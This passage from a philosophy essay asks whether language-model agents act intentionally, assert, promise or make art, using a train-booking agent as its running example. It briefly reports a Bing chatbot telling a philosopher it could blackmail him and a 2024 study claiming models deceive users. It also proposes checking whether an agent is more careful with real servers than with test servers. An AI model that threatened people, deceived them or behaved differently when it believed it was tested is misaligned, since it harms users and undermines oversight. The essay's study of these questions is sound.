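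Keeling and Street think the Queen, a character Roberta plays in a game of pretend with Callum, doesn't act intentionally. Their reason is that we can predict the game just as well from the minds of the two players, who want to keep up the pretence and know how their characters behave. That explanation needs two minds instead of four, because the two characters don't need minds of their own. It also accounts for Callum breaking character to complain when Roberta makes the Queen do something absurd.

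They then ask whether the character in a chatbot can be explained away similarly, as something the user imagines, just as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines that his volleyball, Wilson, is a friend. But a chatbot's behavior can correct its users. Two users who expect it to refuse a request can both find out that they were wrong, whereas two castaways who separately tried to predict Wilson's opinions would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything to correct them.

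Keeling and Street also reject the view that the model has a mind and plays the character, as Roberta plays the Queen. Their reasons are that several models, or copies of one, may contribute to a single conversation, and that outside conversations a trained model behaves much like one that only predicts text. They conclude that, if we accept Dennett's kind of theory, the most plausible explanation is that a model without a mind produces a character with one. They don't extend this conclusion to fictional characters such as Frodo, so it gives us no reason to think that a swindler in a story intends anything.

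Their point about copies is weak. They argue against Birch that a character's mind could continue from one copy of a model to another, as a doctor's might if her replacement had exactly the same memories and dispositions. But if a character's mind can be spread over several copies, it isn't obvious why a model's mind couldn't be. Their other point depends on what later training does to the network. Suppose the clerk whose job is to talk people out of travelling kept buying tickets. The best way to predict the purchases would then be to assume that the network had the same goal in every role, and the helpful assistant would be in the same position as the Queen.

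There is little evidence that a model intends to portray anyone. The verse experiment found a state that prepared for a rhyme, not an intention to play a poet. But the whole system could act intentionally without any such intention. Whether it buys the ticket intentionally depends on whether it has a state about the ticket that guides the purchase.

### The actor and the wallet

An actor who plays a thief takes a prop wallet from another actor's coat. The thief steals it, but the actor steals nothing. Now suppose that one night the wallet is real:

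- The actor knows it's real and keeps it. He has stolen it, and it's no defence that he was playing a thief.
- The director tells him to take a real wallet from a man in the front row, and he does it only for the sake of the scene. He takes a real wallet on purpose, but for an actor's reason and not a thief's.
- A stagehand swapped the wallets without telling him. He takes a real wallet, but he didn't mean to take a real one.

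Whether he took a real wallet on purpose depends on what he knew and why he reached for it. The pretence can't determine this, because it is the same in all three cases.

The booking agent may also be playing a part, but the purchase is real whether or not anyone intended it, because the rail company charges the card £32 and the user gets her seat. The agent was more like the actor who took the wallet for the scene if a state about a real ticket guided the purchase, and more like the actor with the swapped wallet if it treated the rail company's server as a mock-up. Researchers could look for the difference by telling the agent that some servers are only for testing and checking whether it is more careful with the others.

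The comparison with an actor playing a thief is limited, because the actor has his own intentions outside the play. If the network has none, there may be no one playing the assistant as the actor plays the thief. The assistant's own aims might then guide the purchase. On a functional view, the system would be buying the ticket on purpose, because the states it used to play the part would function as real intentions. Or perhaps nothing that functions as an aim guides the purchase, and the assistant is more like a puppet made to lift a wallet. In that case, only the user meant to buy a ticket.

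### The chat game

Frankish asks what language models are doing when they seem to talk to us. To give them the benefit of the doubt, he adopts Dennett's intentional stance. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac had married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that an admirer who wanted to see the place should go there. Frankish thinks we could only have predicted these answers by assuming that ChatGPT believed Balzac had married in Berdychiv. By this standard, it has millions of beliefs. In another trial, however, it said that Balzac had married in Paris.

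Acting intentionally also requires a desire, and here Frankish uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between saying something, what a speaker does in saying it, and what she achieves by saying it. For example, someone who says "You should go" may be advising a friend to go, and may convince her. People usually say things in order to advise, warn or inform someone, and so to have some effect on her. But taking the intentional stance means attributing desires to a system based on its needs, and Frankish can't see what need a language model would meet by informing or advising us.

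A chess computer raises the same puzzle, since it doesn't need the thrill of winning. The simplest answer is that it wants to play chess. Frankish suggests that a language model likewise wants to play what he calls the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation: informative, true, relevant and clear. The user can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction or verse. ChatGPT gave the answer “Berdychiv” because it wanted to play and believed that this was a good move. It didn't inform Frankish of anything. On his account, language models act intentionally, but only by making moves in this game. He calls them “cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt”, meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and only one goal.

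One might object that people are just playing the chat game too. Frankish replies that what people say is connected with everything else they do, and that we need to ascribe more desires to them to make sense of it all. This is a good reply, but it also applies to a language agent, which can write that the 8:15 is the best train and then buy a seat on it. The purchase can't be a move in the chat game, because the game as Frankish describes it has no moves outside language.

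Suppose the agent emails the user her itinerary and the message bounces. If the agent only wanted to play the chat game, it has already made a good move, but if it wanted to inform her, it should look for another address or send a text message. If agents reliably do this, we can predict their behaviour better by ascribing to them a desire to inform. Frankish could object that the agent still has no need to inform anyone. But he accepts that a chess computer can want to play chess without needing to, so on his account a desire doesn't always require a need.

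### Asserting

Asserting seems to require a particular kind of intention. On an influential analysis inspired by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, someone asserts that it is raining if she utters a sentence with that meaning and intends her hearer to believe it because he recognises her intention. If she leaves a wet umbrella in the hall so that he will think it is raining, she hasn't asserted anything.

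Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn have argued that language models can't make assertions because they can't form intentions. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel suggest that a speaker only needs an objective, which we might more readily grant to a machine. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, accepts for the sake of argument that models have intentions or objectives, but denies that these can be about anyone's mental states:

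1. A system that learns only from statistical associations can't learn what causes what.
2. Standard language models learn only from statistical associations.
3. Understanding beliefs and intentions requires a theory of mind, which is a theory of what mental states cause and what causes them.
4. So language models don't understand beliefs or intentions, and can't intend to affect a hearer's beliefs.
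5. Asserting, and probably every other act we perform in saying something, requires an intention about a hearer's mind.
6. So language models can't perform such acts.

The first two steps come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates them with church records from Murcia, in Spain, between 1600 and 1836. The probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The researchers who studied the records think the explanation is that droughts lead people to pray, and that in Murcia droughts also tend to lead to rain. If we write do(prayer) for making people pray whatever the weather, then

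P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain).

Someone who saw only the records of prayer and rain couldn't tell whether prayer was bringing the rain.

The second step is the easiest to doubt. Text includes causal claims and descriptions of experiments as well as records of correlations. Reinforcement learning also lets a model learn from the results of its own output. An agent that cancels a booking and sees the refund arrive is more like someone who prays on random days and checks for rain than like someone reading the records. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic than Pearl about what models can learn, but assumes Pearl's view to see what follows from it.

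Several studies seem to show directly that models have a theory of mind. In a standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a child has to understand that Sally's belief is false. According to Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 did as well on such tests in 2023 as six-year-old children. James Strachan and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat people at every kind of task tested except understanding when someone has made a tactless remark. Winnie Street and colleagues asked about beliefs nested six deep, as in “I know that you believe that I want you to imagine...”, and GPT-4 got 93% right, compared with 82% for people.

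Tiehen admits that these results would refute his argument if taken at face value, since six-year-olds obviously make assertions. He replies that the models may have passed the tests in a different way. A child can't see Joanna's pain and has to infer it from her crying. A model reads “Joanna is crying because she is in pain”, where the word “pain” is as visible as “crying”, and it can learn how the two words go together without thinking about pain. The example of the octopus and the coconut raises much the same worry.

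Tiehen adds that a model with a theory of mind should constantly use it to get what it wants, by lying, threatening, pleading and bargaining. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it didn't follow up. Tiehen says that regular lies or threats in pursuit of a goal would be far better evidence of a theory of mind than test scores. He also accepts as relevant a 2024 study in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues claim to show models trying to deceive their users.

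But a person can understand other people and never threaten them, because she has no goal that a threat would serve or because her parents taught her not to. Likewise, a model that doesn't make threats may lack such a goal, or its training may have discouraged threats. A more innocent behavior would make a better test. Suppose the rail company moves the 8:15 from platform 3 to platform 7. Researchers could vary whether the user has already seen the announcement, and check whether the booking agent tells her about the change only when she hasn't seen it. They could then look for an internal state that represents what she believes, alter that state, and see whether the agent still sends the message.

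In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne look for a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they think there are weighty considerations on both sides. They reject the view that a chatbot asserts things only as a proxy, for instance for the company that runs it, and the view that its assertions are a kind of fiction. Drawing on how assertion develops in children, they argue that chatbots make “proto-assertions”.

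A toddler who shouts "Train!" as one goes past seems to tell us something, though she probably has no intention about how we will recognise her intention. Tiehen suggests that proto-assertion might only require a speaker to express a belief, which a model could perhaps do without a theory of mind. This account fits the booking agent's "Your train leaves at 8:15" quite well, but it leaves open whether the agent produced the sentence on purpose, since people can express fear by screaming without meaning to scream.

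Tiehen grants that a model's sentences have their conventional meanings, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that even literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. But a departure board also displays sentences that nobody composed individually, and passengers rightly take them to mean something. If the intentions of the people who set up the board explain this, we would need a reason why the intentions of a chatbot's developers can't give its sentences meaning in the same way.

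### Promising

When the booking agent writes “I'll get you on the 8:15”, it sounds like a promise. But whether it is one doesn't depend on whether the agent intends to buy the ticket. A man who promises to repay a loan but never means to repay it has still promised, because he has put himself under an obligation that the lender can hold him to.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models can't take on commitments, however capable they become. To take on a commitment, a speaker needs a place in a practice where others can challenge her, penalise her and stop trusting her word, and where she bears the consequences. In a conversation with a language model, only people have such a place. Fenoglio doesn't think any experiment on a model's behaviour could show otherwise, including experiments on whether it can report its own states. But he leaves open whether future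 institutions could give AI systems such a place.

This seems right about today's agents. If the agent forgets the ticket, the user can complain to the company that sells it, but she can do little to the agent. The agent may bind her to a contract with the rail company without being able to bind itself. Still, an agent can have intentions without having the standing to make a commitment, just as a five-year-old can intend to give back a toy even though she can't take out a loan.

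### Making art

Many philosophers of art deny that AI systems can be artists because they lack intentions. *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019) objects that art software never formed an independent intention to make art, whereas a human artist is free to do something else. Claire Anscomb argues that AI systems can't yet form intentions, and so can't use skill and judgement to carry them out. In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thomson-Jones accepts that following rules can be creative, but only for an agent. She thinks the rules of generative AI model some functions of agency but can't produce agency itself, which is the same argument as the one about the storm.

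Intentional action doesn't seem to require the freedom to refuse. A portrait painter who can't afford to turn down a commission still paints the portrait on purpose.

*Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, by Williams and his co-authors, disputes the claim about intentions, arguing that some models may have every kind of intention an artist needs. According to PhilPeople, the paper doesn't conclude that any model is an artist, only that if something still prevents models from being artists, it is unlikely to be a lack of intentions. It might be a lack of consciousness, for instance. The IAI magazine article *There's no such thing as AI art* points out that if art requires creativity and creativity requires consciousness, a system without consciousness can't make art.

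Claude's rhymes are some evidence that a model can aim at part of a poem. An artist would normally also compare a draft with what she wanted and revise it. Researchers could ask a model for a sad poem, let it revise several drafts, and alter an internal state that seems to represent the sadness it is aiming for. If the revisions changed to match, this would be better evidence of an artistic intention than a rhyme planned in advance. Some people think an artist must also intend her audience to respond in a certain way. If they are right, Tiehen's argument about other people's minds would also apply to art.

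### Which acts a simulation can carry out

Some acts require only the right result under the right rules. A program that simulates a chess player and takes its opponent's queen has really taken it. In the same sense, a language agent or a simple script can add up fares, send an email, cancel a booking and charge a card, whether or not it is also simulating a person who does these things.

Other acts depend on what the performer has in mind. Nobody can lie by accident, for example. Whether a simulation can fully perform such an act is still disputed, and the answer may differ between acts. To buy a ticket on purpose, a system needs an aim about the ticket. If Strawson's analysis is right, asserting that the train leaves at 8:15 also requires an intention about what someone else will believe. On Fenoglio's account, promising requires a standing that people would have to give the system. So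 we could consistently hold that the booking agent buys the ticket on purpose but can't promise to buy it.
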